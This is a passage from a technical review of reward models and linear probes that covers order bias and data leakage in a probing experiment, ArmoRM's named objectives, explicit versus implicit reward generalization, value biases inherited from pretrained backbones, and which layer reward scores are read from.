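The order part averaged +1.26. Like an intercept in the pairwise regression, it favors one position whatever the answers contain. If A is the preferred answer and the content part is −0.4, the content part favors the wrong answer. But adding the average order part brings the score to 0.86 when A comes first, and the old test counted that as correct. Scoring both orders and using only the content part gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

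Version 1 checked for order effects by swapping the answers in 100 pairs. Kirin's scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, but a correlation doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, so this check could not detect the bias. The bias also made accuracy seem to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the data and fall to 62.4% by the fifth, which version 1 attributed to the learning-rate schedule. With both orders scored, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% without a peak. The apparent peak came from the order bias, which grew and then disappeared during training.

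For the probe on differences, each pair supplied two rows, d and −d, with opposite labels. Kirin split the data by row, so the test set contained negated copies of training examples. Since w·(−d) = −(w·d), a probe that has memorized the label of d also gets −d right. Splitting by pair avoids this by keeping both rows in the same set.

The same mistake pushed the single-answer probe's accuracy below chance. For 74% of its test answers, the other answer from the pair was in the training set. Both answers came from the same conversation but had opposite labels, so when the probe picked up features of the conversation, it tended to give the test answer the other answer's label, which was wrong.

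*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes whether language models represent the direction of cause and effect, avoids this leak by keeping each question and its reversed version on the same side of the split. Reward data often need the stricter rule of splitting by prompt, because judges may rank several answers to one prompt, and the resulting pairs share answers.

**Keeping the final answers.** Version 2 fixed the split but cut long conversations to their first 384 tokens, which removed some of the final answers, the only part that differed within a pair. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, including 34 that had been identical before it. The probe gave both conversations in each of these pairs the same score, and the scoring rule counted ties as errors. Accuracy was 56.5% overall and 61.5% on the pairs that still differed. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead and giving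 ties half credit raised overall accuracy to 60.6% for a probe that read the states from all four runs through the layers. A probe that read only the states from the last run reached 61.5%, the figure in the table.

Simple rules performed much worse on the same pairs. Choosing the longer answer was right 51.8% of the time, and choosing the answer with the longer hidden-state vector was right 52.9%. A regression on the differences in both lengths also reached 52.9%. The linear probe therefore does more than apply a simple length rule, though it may still combine length with other features. Testing that would require pairs matched for length.

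These results show that a frozen language model holds some information about human preference in an easily readable form. They come from one family of models and one dataset. Kirin tested the evaluator and the linear probes on different pairs, so the three-point gap between them doesn't measure what nonlinearity adds.

### Why a linear probe cannot settle whether preference is a comparison

Version 1 also argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between two answers rather than as a property of each, because the probe on differences did much better than the probe on single answers. The corrected figures remove most of that gap. When both probes rank the same pairs, they score 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

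Even a large gap would not have supported the argument, because the two probes differ only in how Kirin trained them. The probe on differences scores a pair with w·d, which equals w·h for one answer minus w·h for the other. Both probes therefore give each answer a single value, and neither can represent a preference that exists only in comparison, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so rock would need a higher value than paper, but paper beats rock. A linear probe's success also doesn't prove that preference is a property of each answer, since separate values can predict many comparisons without capturing all of them.

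To test this properly, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks. One scored each answer separately and subtracted the scores, reaching 64.9% accuracy. The other read both answers together and reached 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counted as unresolved under the rule Kirin had fixed in advance. The difference was −0.3 points in a secondary comparison using the states from all four runs, and 0.0 points in another using a different version of Ouro.

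A reward model's scalar head also gives each answer its own value. Kirin's result suggests that this restriction reduces accuracy on HH-RLHF only slightly, at least for networks this small.

### What ArmoRM's 19 names establish

ArmoRM comes closer than most reward models to being a set of probes. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it by freezing the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model. They saved the final hidden state of each answer's last token and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings by ordinary linear regression, a step they call "linear probing". The ratings, some from people and others from GPT-4, came from eight datasets and covered qualities such as correctness, verbosity, honesty, safety and the readability of code.

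A small network, the gate, then reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and produces 19 weights that add up to one. Because most of the outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity, Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple of the verbosity output from each. The final score is

R = Σ g_i(x) (r_i − λ_i r_verbosity),

where r_i is the i-th output, g_i(x) is its weight for prompt x, and λ_i is set so that the corrected output has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

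ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. Its reasoning score was 97.3, up from 86.4. Both heads read the same hidden states and are linear for any given prompt, so the original head had left some usable information about reasoning in those states untapped. ArmoRM's training also used additional data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, which may have helped the new outputs and the gate extract that information.

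The names of the outputs are harder to interpret. In an example from Wang and colleagues' documentation for ArmoRM, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficient in the final score, 0.199, belongs to the output for code complexity, although the conversation contains no code.

An informal analysis of the 19 outputs used 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF. For each output, it trained a probe to predict from the final hidden state whether an answer would score above the median. Accuracies ranged from 0.738 to 0.923. Each output is itself a weighted sum of the same hidden state, so a probe could be right every time by copying the output's weights and setting its threshold at the median. This would work even if the weights were random, so the accuracies do not show that the backbone represents 19 named qualities.

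The accuracies fell short of 100% because the analysis first compressed the hidden states to 50 directions, which kept 79.8% of their variance. For an output with random weights, these directions would carry about the same share of the score's variance on average. The best prediction from the compressed states would then have a correlation of √0.798 = 0.893 with the full score. If both are normally distributed, the probe's accuracy would be

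1/2 + arcsin(0.893)/π ≈ 0.85.

Random weights would therefore produce an accuracy well within the reported range. The probes show that compression preserved much of each score, but not that the output called "honesty" measures honesty. The analysis also used several labels that are not on ArmoRM's official list, including "engagement", which had the highest accuracy.

Of the 171 possible pairs of outputs, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and helpfulness and correctness reached 0.94. Yet the outputs' weight vectors were nearly at right angles. Outputs with such weight vectors can still be strongly correlated when hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. For example, take the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and suppose the hidden state's two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Each output then has a variance of 10, their covariance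 is 9 − 1 = 8, and their correlation is 0.8.

These correlations mean that ArmoRM doesn't provide 19 independent measurements. The names could still be right, because correct answers usually are more helpful, so even accurate measures of correctness and helpfulness would be correlated. Testing a name requires outside ratings and answers that differ mainly in the named quality. The same analysis did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities. In pairs that differed in verbosity but little in the other four qualities, the verbosity output picked the wordier answer 95% of the time. In pairs chosen the same way for helpfulness, the helpfulness output picked the more helpful answer 67% of the time, and several other outputs did better. The evidence for the name "verbosity" is therefore much stronger than the evidence for "helpfulness".

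### Checks for a claim about a reward head

The statement that a reward head "rewards confident tone" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain information about tone. | A probe predicts outside ratings of tone on new prompts and beats both simple rules and a control task. |
| The probe reads tone itself. | It stays accurate on pairs matched for length, correctness and topic. |
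| The head uses what the probe reads. | Removing the probe's direction changes scores more than removing random directions. |
| The whole reward model rewards tone. | Rewriting answers to sound more confident, with the same content, raises their scores. |
| Tone can outweigh correctness. | Confident wrong answers outscore hesitant correct ones. |

The rewriting test doesn't use a probe. A reward model can fail it even if no probe for tone detects it, because the backbone may represent tone in a way that a linear probe can't read. The removal test can show that the head uses a direction even when rewriting has no overall effect on the score, because a rewrite may also move the hidden state along other directions that cancel the change.

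## What the head takes from the pretrained network

A linear head must give two answers the same score if the backbone gives them the same final hidden state, even if one is a valid proof and the other is an invalid one.

How well a reward head works on a frozen network depends on the task. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, put linear heads on frozen versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text. In one task, the head had to score a web caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Training the head alone worked as well as training the whole network. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, by contrast, training the whole network raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. A likely reason is that the pretrained network already represents whether a caption fits an image, while a weighted sum of its hidden states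 captures less of what decides the curated preferences.

The backbone also determines how the head scores answers unlike any in the training data. This can help when a familiar answer is worded in a new way, but it can hurt when the score depends on associations that no judge endorsed.

### How one training pair changes the score of an unseen answer

With a frozen backbone, one step of gradient descent on a preference pair adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to the head vector, where η is again the step size and g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the model's prediction error on that pair. Razin and colleagues use this to work out what happens to any other answer. If its hidden state is h, its score changes by

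Δr = ηg × h·(h⁺ − h⁻).

An answer's score goes up if its hidden state h is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The wording of the three answers affects the result only through their hidden states.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first representing agreement and the second formality. The chosen answer is "yes", with h⁺ = (1, 0.2), and the rejected answer is "no", with h⁻ = (−1, 0.1). Their difference, h⁺ − h⁻, is (2, 0.1). Two answers that never occur in training, "certainly" at (0.9, 0.8) and "nope" at (−0.9, −0.6), have inner products of 1.88 and −1.86 with this difference. With ηg = 0.1, the score of "certainly" rises by 0.188 and that of "nope" falls by 0.186.

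These changes add up over training, so an answer's final score, apart from the contribution of the starting weights, is a weighted sum of the inner products between its hidden state and the difference vectors of the training pairs. How the head generalizes therefore depends on which texts the backbone gives similar hidden states. Language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase should score about the same as the original.

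### Rewards computed from token probabilities

An implicit reward model has no head. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is usually the model it started from, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it amounts to fitting this reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. Razin and colleagues call a model with a linear head an explicit reward model. Both types can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss, so a comparison can isolate the way they compute the reward.

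To make the comparison simple, keep the hidden states fixed again and train only the unembedding matrix, which turns them into token probabilities. The change in an unseen answer's reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the unseen answer and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient. For token a in the unseen answer and token b in the training answer, the coefficient is

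ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) π(v | context of b),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Terms from the chosen answer are added, and terms from the rejected answer are subtracted. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens match. When they differ it can be negative, especially if each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

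Suppose a prompt allows four one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.4 for "sure", 0.3 for "certainly", 0.2 for "never" and 0.1 for "nope". The training pair prefers "sure" to "never". The last term of the coefficient is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3. Changes in reward are given in units of ηgβ² times the squared length of the prompt's hidden state. For "certainly", the coefficient is −0.4 with "sure" and −0.2 with "never", so its reward changes by −0.2. For "nope", the coefficients are −0.2 and 0, so its reward also changes by −0.2. The reward for "sure" rises by 0.8 and that for "never" falls by 1.2, while the difference between the rewards for "certainly" and "nope" stays the same.

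### What the theorem guarantees

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, and both types of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough step size. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training answers.

Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training data perfectly. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly.

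The result for the implicit model follows from the unembedding matrix having a separate row for each token. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities for the same prompt, so the normalizing term, which involves all the other tokens, cancels. Training therefore changes only the rows of tokens that occur as training answers. Two unseen tokens keep their original rows, so their rewards remain tied, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

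The explicit model's guarantee depends on the backbone. If the hidden state for "certainly" lies on the wrong side of the maximum-margin direction, the guarantee does not cover it. The implicit model also has less difficulty in practice than in the theorem, because real answers have many tokens, most of which also appear in training answers.

### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, using 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". This time they trained all the weights, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

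Both types of reward model ranked every pair of original answers correctly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked 2.2% of pairs correctly on the training prompts and 1.9% on the test prompts.

Much of the explicit models' success was available before preference training. The researchers computed the maximum-margin direction for the training answers from the hidden states of the original language models. This direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. The original models already separated agreement from disagreement in a way that carried over to new wording.

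The implicit models' 2% is more surprising, since ties would have given 50%. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of another with the same meaning but different tokens. The choice of sentences probably also contributed to the near-zero figure. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", and so do half of the rejected training answers, so making "My judgement: no" less likely could also make "My response would be certainly" less likely. The models would still be relying on tokens in that case.

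### Chat and mathematics

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with synthetic feedback, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked by hand, one had changed the meaning.

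The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six language models and three training runs for each.

| Test set | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on math: explicit | Trained on math: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
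| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on the original, paraphrased and translated answers, and Razin and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to changes in wording. But rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by about as much as the implicit models', or more. Paraphrasing lowered it by 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the implicit models, and translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points, compared with 3.0. Razin and colleagues would reply that even the original test set involves some rewording, since its answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. On that view, the explicit models' 10.6-point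 lead on that set also reflects robustness to rewording.

The models trained on mathematics give clearer evidence. The explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on RewardMATH, their own test set, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the switch between datasets as a change of wording within one subject. The explicit models scored even higher on RewardBench's pairs than on RewardMATH, so they may have relied partly on a stylistic difference between correct and incorrect solutions that the two datasets share.

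When the subject changed, the implicit models often did as well as the explicit models or better. After training on chat, they tied with the explicit models on RewardMATH, led by 7.6 points on code, and led by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit models were close to chance. After training on mathematics, they led by 13.6 points on code, but neither type reached 50% on any chat set. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage open. A developer who expects new subjects therefore can't assume that a linear head is safer.

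Results from public models show a difference in the same direction as the chat experiment but are harder to interpret. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an implicit reward model from a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4%, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.0%. The two learned from different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

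### Other explanations for the gap

An implicit reward model can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to produce them, which counts against the rival explanation that its job is harder because it must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit models told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, but could not generate a single valid cycle.

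Two smaller differences between the types also do not explain the gap. An implicit reward uses hidden states from the middle of the answer, but explicit models that averaged the hidden states of the whole answer showed the same pattern as ordinary explicit models. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward made no important difference either.

The linear head may not be essential. Razin and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. These scored 66.7% on the paraphrases after training on chat, close to the explicit models, and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on mathematics. Like a linear head, they compute every reward by applying the same output weights to a hidden state that comes after the full answer. An implicit reward model instead uses a different row of weights for each token in the answer.

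### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Hidden states that place paraphrases close together also contain other associations from pretraining. To find out which of these affect the score, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. The scores rank all one-token answers without sampling text from a policy.

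The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how the rankings differed. A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Some of the other unwanted patterns in the scores may not be inherited from the backbone. The models gave low scores to references to identity groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training on harmlessness data, in which such words may appear mostly in offensive contexts.

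Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the contrast between love and freedom using a dictionary from psychology. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "family"). They gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

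For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that simply gave higher scores to one group of words would have favored that group in both cases. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

Both families rated communion words highly, so they differ in degree. Among tokens that the two vocabularies share, the top ten for Gemma-based models contained on average five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based models contained on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

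### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words as answers. They found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it predates instruction tuning and reward-model training.

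They also compared the two language models over the whole shared vocabulary, using a variant of the implicit reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p).

The second factor is the log-ratio from an implicit reward model, with Gemma as the reference. The first factor reduces the influence of tokens that neither model would produce but that could have huge log-ratios. As a test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure recovered those words.

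In the comparison of the original models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. In a repeat of the comparison across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This is good evidence that the difference comes from the language models, but it doesn't explain how the difference gets into the reward. A reward model discards the unembedding matrix that produced these probabilities and learns a new head from preference data. The association must therefore persist in the hidden states, or in how they change during training. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

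### How much preference data removes the difference

Public reward models differ in many ways besides the backbone, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and training settings for both models in each comparison. They trained one Llama model and one Gemma model on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

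In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained.

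The gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared with about 100,000 or more preference pairs. Which of the two collections the pairs came from made little difference. This result weakens Christian and colleagues' broader conclusion that preference modeling cannot readily overcome such biases. Public preference collections now contain millions of pairs, although large parts of them may be irrelevant to these values.

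Two further results show that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. The researchers' model built on a third backbone, Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run, and persisted even with 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Another developer's reward model also showed a large gap between its Llama-based and Gemma-based versions, even though it was trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer kept the original language head and added a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too.

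In all their own runs, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone more freely and might remove more of the difference, or remove it with less data. One-word answers are also unlike most preference data, so they may show inherited associations at their strongest. The earlier study found similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which gives some reason to expect the effect in longer text.

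### Why robustness and inherited values come together

The update rule for a linear head suggests how both results could arise. For two unseen answers with hidden states h₁ and h₂, one training pair changes the gap between their scores by

ηg × (h₁ − h₂)·(h⁺ − h⁻).

If the two answers are paraphrases, h₁ − h₂ is small and the gap between their scores hardly changes. Suppose instead that the answers are "love" and "freedom", and that in the training pair a judge preferred a considerate reply to a curt one. The effect then depends on the backbone. If the difference between considerate and curt replies points partly in the direction from "freedom" to "love", every such pair raises "love" relative to "freedom", although no judge compared the two. If the two differences are unrelated, the same pairs leave the gap unchanged, and if they are opposed, the pairs lower "love" relative to "freedom".

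Nobody has tested this account on the Llama and Gemma models, and it leaves out changes to the backbone. But Li and colleagues found a similar effect with frozen backbones. They trained heads on the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, using caption pairs made in the same way for both. Length affected the score in opposite directions in the two models. The method of making the pairs did not determine the direction of the effect, which depended on the backbone.

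Robustness to paraphrase therefore does not protect a reward model against inherited values. A model that favors communion because of its pretrained network will probably still favor it when the wording changes, which makes the bias more consistent. Adding more paraphrases to the test set would not reveal the problem.

The policy may also inherit values from its own base model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) examined how policies balance honesty against kindness, such as when telling someone their cake was bad. The researchers trained policies from Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, using DPO and reinforcement learning. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the Qwen-based policies generally kept putting more weight on being informative. In RLHF, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model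 helps preserve such tendencies, and the reward model can add tendencies from its own backbone.

Training reward models from several backbones on the same preference pairs, as Christian and colleagues did, can reveal some of these inherited preferences. Where the models rank answers differently, the preference data and training did not fully determine the ranking. Matching rankings are harder to interpret, because backbones pretrained on similar text may share the same bias.

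## Which layer the score is read from

The reward head usually reads the last layer's hidden state, a design *Probing Preference Representations* also describes. This is largely because the head replaces the unembedding matrix. But every layer produces a vector of the same size, so a developer could attach the head halfway up the network and discard the layers above it, or give the head the hidden states of several layers at once.

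One reason to try reading the score from an earlier layer is that pretraining shapes the last layers to predict the next token, which is a different task from summarizing an answer. At the end of a finished answer, the most likely next token is an end-of-turn marker, whether the answer is good or bad. If the last layers mostly encode that prediction, information about quality may be easier to read from earlier layers.

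### Middle layers on general language tasks

By 2019, researchers were asking which layers of models such as BERT hold grammar and which hold meaning. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The improvement ranged from 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The experiments tested what the paper describes as the conventional view, that early layers capture only low-level cues and the last layer gives the most useful representation. They used each layer's hidden states as input to the tasks, and covered Pythia and Llama 3, which predict text from left to right, BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

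Their explanation is that middle layers compress the text, discarding noise but keeping what matters, while the last layer becomes too specialized for pretraining. They measure compression with an entropy,

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. If two directions have equal shares, S is 0.693. If one has 90%, S falls to 0.325, and the representation is more compressed. In Pythia, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, around the depth where the hidden states are most useful for other tasks.

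Image models suggest that the training objective matters. An image transformer trained to predict the next patch showed the same dip and performed best at its middle layers, while four trained with other objectives kept improving up to the last layer. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last one even though its entropy stays fairly level.

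### Preference in frozen models, layer by layer

Researchers compare layers on preference data by training a separate probe on each layer. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains each probe on the difference between the last-token states of the chosen and rejected answers.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, probed models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and preference-tuned models did about as well as pretrained ones. Accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. It leveled off at around 60% on HH-RLHF, close to the 63% rate at which people agree on those pairs, but passed 75% on Nectar. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend reading layers between one half and two thirds of the way up. *Beyond the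 Surface*, a 2025 paper on language models that grade answers, also found that middle-to-upper layers often match human judgments better than the last layer does.

Even when several layers hold the same information, one head vector may not work for all of them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for a model's own preferences. The probes' predictions already correlated with those preferences at about 0.6 at layer 2, but their directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26 onward. Each layer therefore needs its own head, because projecting a middle layer's hidden state onto the final head vector can miss a preference that a probe trained on that layer would find.

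### How much in-domain labels explain

The largest reported benefit from choosing a layer comes from *JudgeBreak* (2026), a benchmark with 95 settings that include creative writing, summarization, safety and ten languages. Its probes read a frozen Qwen3-32B at a layer chosen by cross-validation on each setting's labels. They averaged 78.1% accuracy on pairs, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge without task-specific training. Layer selection added 8 points on average, so without it the probes would have averaged about 70%, no better than the reward model or judge. The probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings, so much of their average lead comes from large gains in some settings.

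Those gains depend heavily on labels from the same domain. On creative writing judged by experts, the probes reached 96%, while reward models scored 11% to 15%. A reward model that is wrong this consistently still separates good writing from bad, but ranks the bad writing higher. Reversing its ranking would give 85% to 89%, and a handful of labeled pairs would be enough to show that this is needed. Learning the direction of the experts' preferences could therefore account for all but 7 to 11 points of the gap.

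Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Opening LLM Judges*. They trained probes on the hidden states of 50 frozen language models, each of which judged which of two answers was better. Probes trained with labels from the benchmark they were tested on beat the judges' own verdicts on all eight benchmarks. When the probes were trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the remaining one, they beat the verdicts on only one of the eight.

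A fairer test of frozen hidden states compares them with a model whose weights can change, trained on the same labels. Each row of the table below shows this comparison, with accuracies in percent. LoRA is low-rank adaptation, which Christian and colleagues also used.

| Experiment | Labels | Probe on frozen model | Model trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and Beloucif, HH-RLHF | 500 | 57.7 | 56.5 (LoRA) |
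| Galatolo and Beloucif, UltraFeedback | 500 | 62.1 | 57.2 (LoRA) |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, Nectar | 500 | 75.3 | 85.5 (LoRA) |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, average of three benchmarks | 256 | 63.4 | 72.4 (LoRA) |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, 24-billion-parameter judge | 3,349 | 75.3 | 65.9 (all weights) |

Neither method wins consistently. In the last row, Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard training recipe without tuning it, and excluding safety pairs narrows the gap from 9.4 points to 6.6. *JudgeBreak*'s 8-point lead therefore doesn't show that a frozen middle layer would beat a reward model trained on the same labels.

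Layer selection also needs separate data from the final accuracy estimate. Suppose the probes on all 64 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher tests each one on 200 pairs. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 64 probes would appear about 7 points more accurate than it is. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but an unbiased estimate still requires pairs that were not used to choose the layer. *JudgeBreak* also found that the best layers for one architecture do not carry over to another, so researchers need to repeat the search for each new backbone.

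### A linear reward model that reads every layer

A head can also read all the layers instead of one. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether they could predict from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B if the model's solution to a mathematics problem was correct. For 3,000 problems from the MATH dataset, they averaged each layer's hidden states over the solution, compressed the average to 50 dimensions and trained a linear classifier on the result. Its accuracy was about 80% at every layer.

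A classifier could reach much of that accuracy without checking any solution, by detecting hard problems, on which the model usually fails. The equally good results from the earliest layers fit this explanation. Best-of-N selection is a stricter test because all the candidates answer the same problem.

For that test, Guo and colleagues built a linear reward model called SWIFT. It joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t for each token t. Two linear maps turn that vector into a token reward r_t and, after a sigmoid, a weight g_t. The score is the weighted average

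R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

For Llama 3.1 8B this takes about 270,000 parameters. The researchers trained SWIFT separately for each dataset and each language model, on 6,000 problems with eight solutions per problem, each labeled correct or incorrect. They compared it with six public reward models and with a version of one of them, EurusRM-7B, trained further on the same data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three language models and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

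| Dataset | SWIFT | Best public reward model | EurusRM-7B trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

SWIFT still outperforms EurusRM-7B by 0.6 to 8.0 points when both have the same labels, so in-domain data do not fully explain its advantage. SWIFT also reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, while a separate reward model receives only the text. Those hidden states may record how uncertain the model was.

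These results don't show that the middle layers are necessary. On three mathematics datasets, a version for Llama 3.1 8B that read only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 averaged 74.5%, compared with 74.6% for all layers. Much of the information is therefore redundant, but the comparison doesn't test a version that reads only layer 32, the last layer.

### Reward information in a few coordinates

If the same information appears at many layers, a head may also need only a small part of each hidden state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small nonlinear probes to predict whether a language model would answer correctly, before it began its answer. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Predictions hardly worsened even when fewer than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates remained. Xu and colleagues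 call these remaining coordinates "value neurons".

They also tested whether the model uses these coordinates. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems, setting the top 1% to zero at layer 2 reduced accuracy to 37.0%. Doing the same at layer 5 reduced it to 1.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never reduced accuracy by more than 1.8 points. The layer-2 intervention also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

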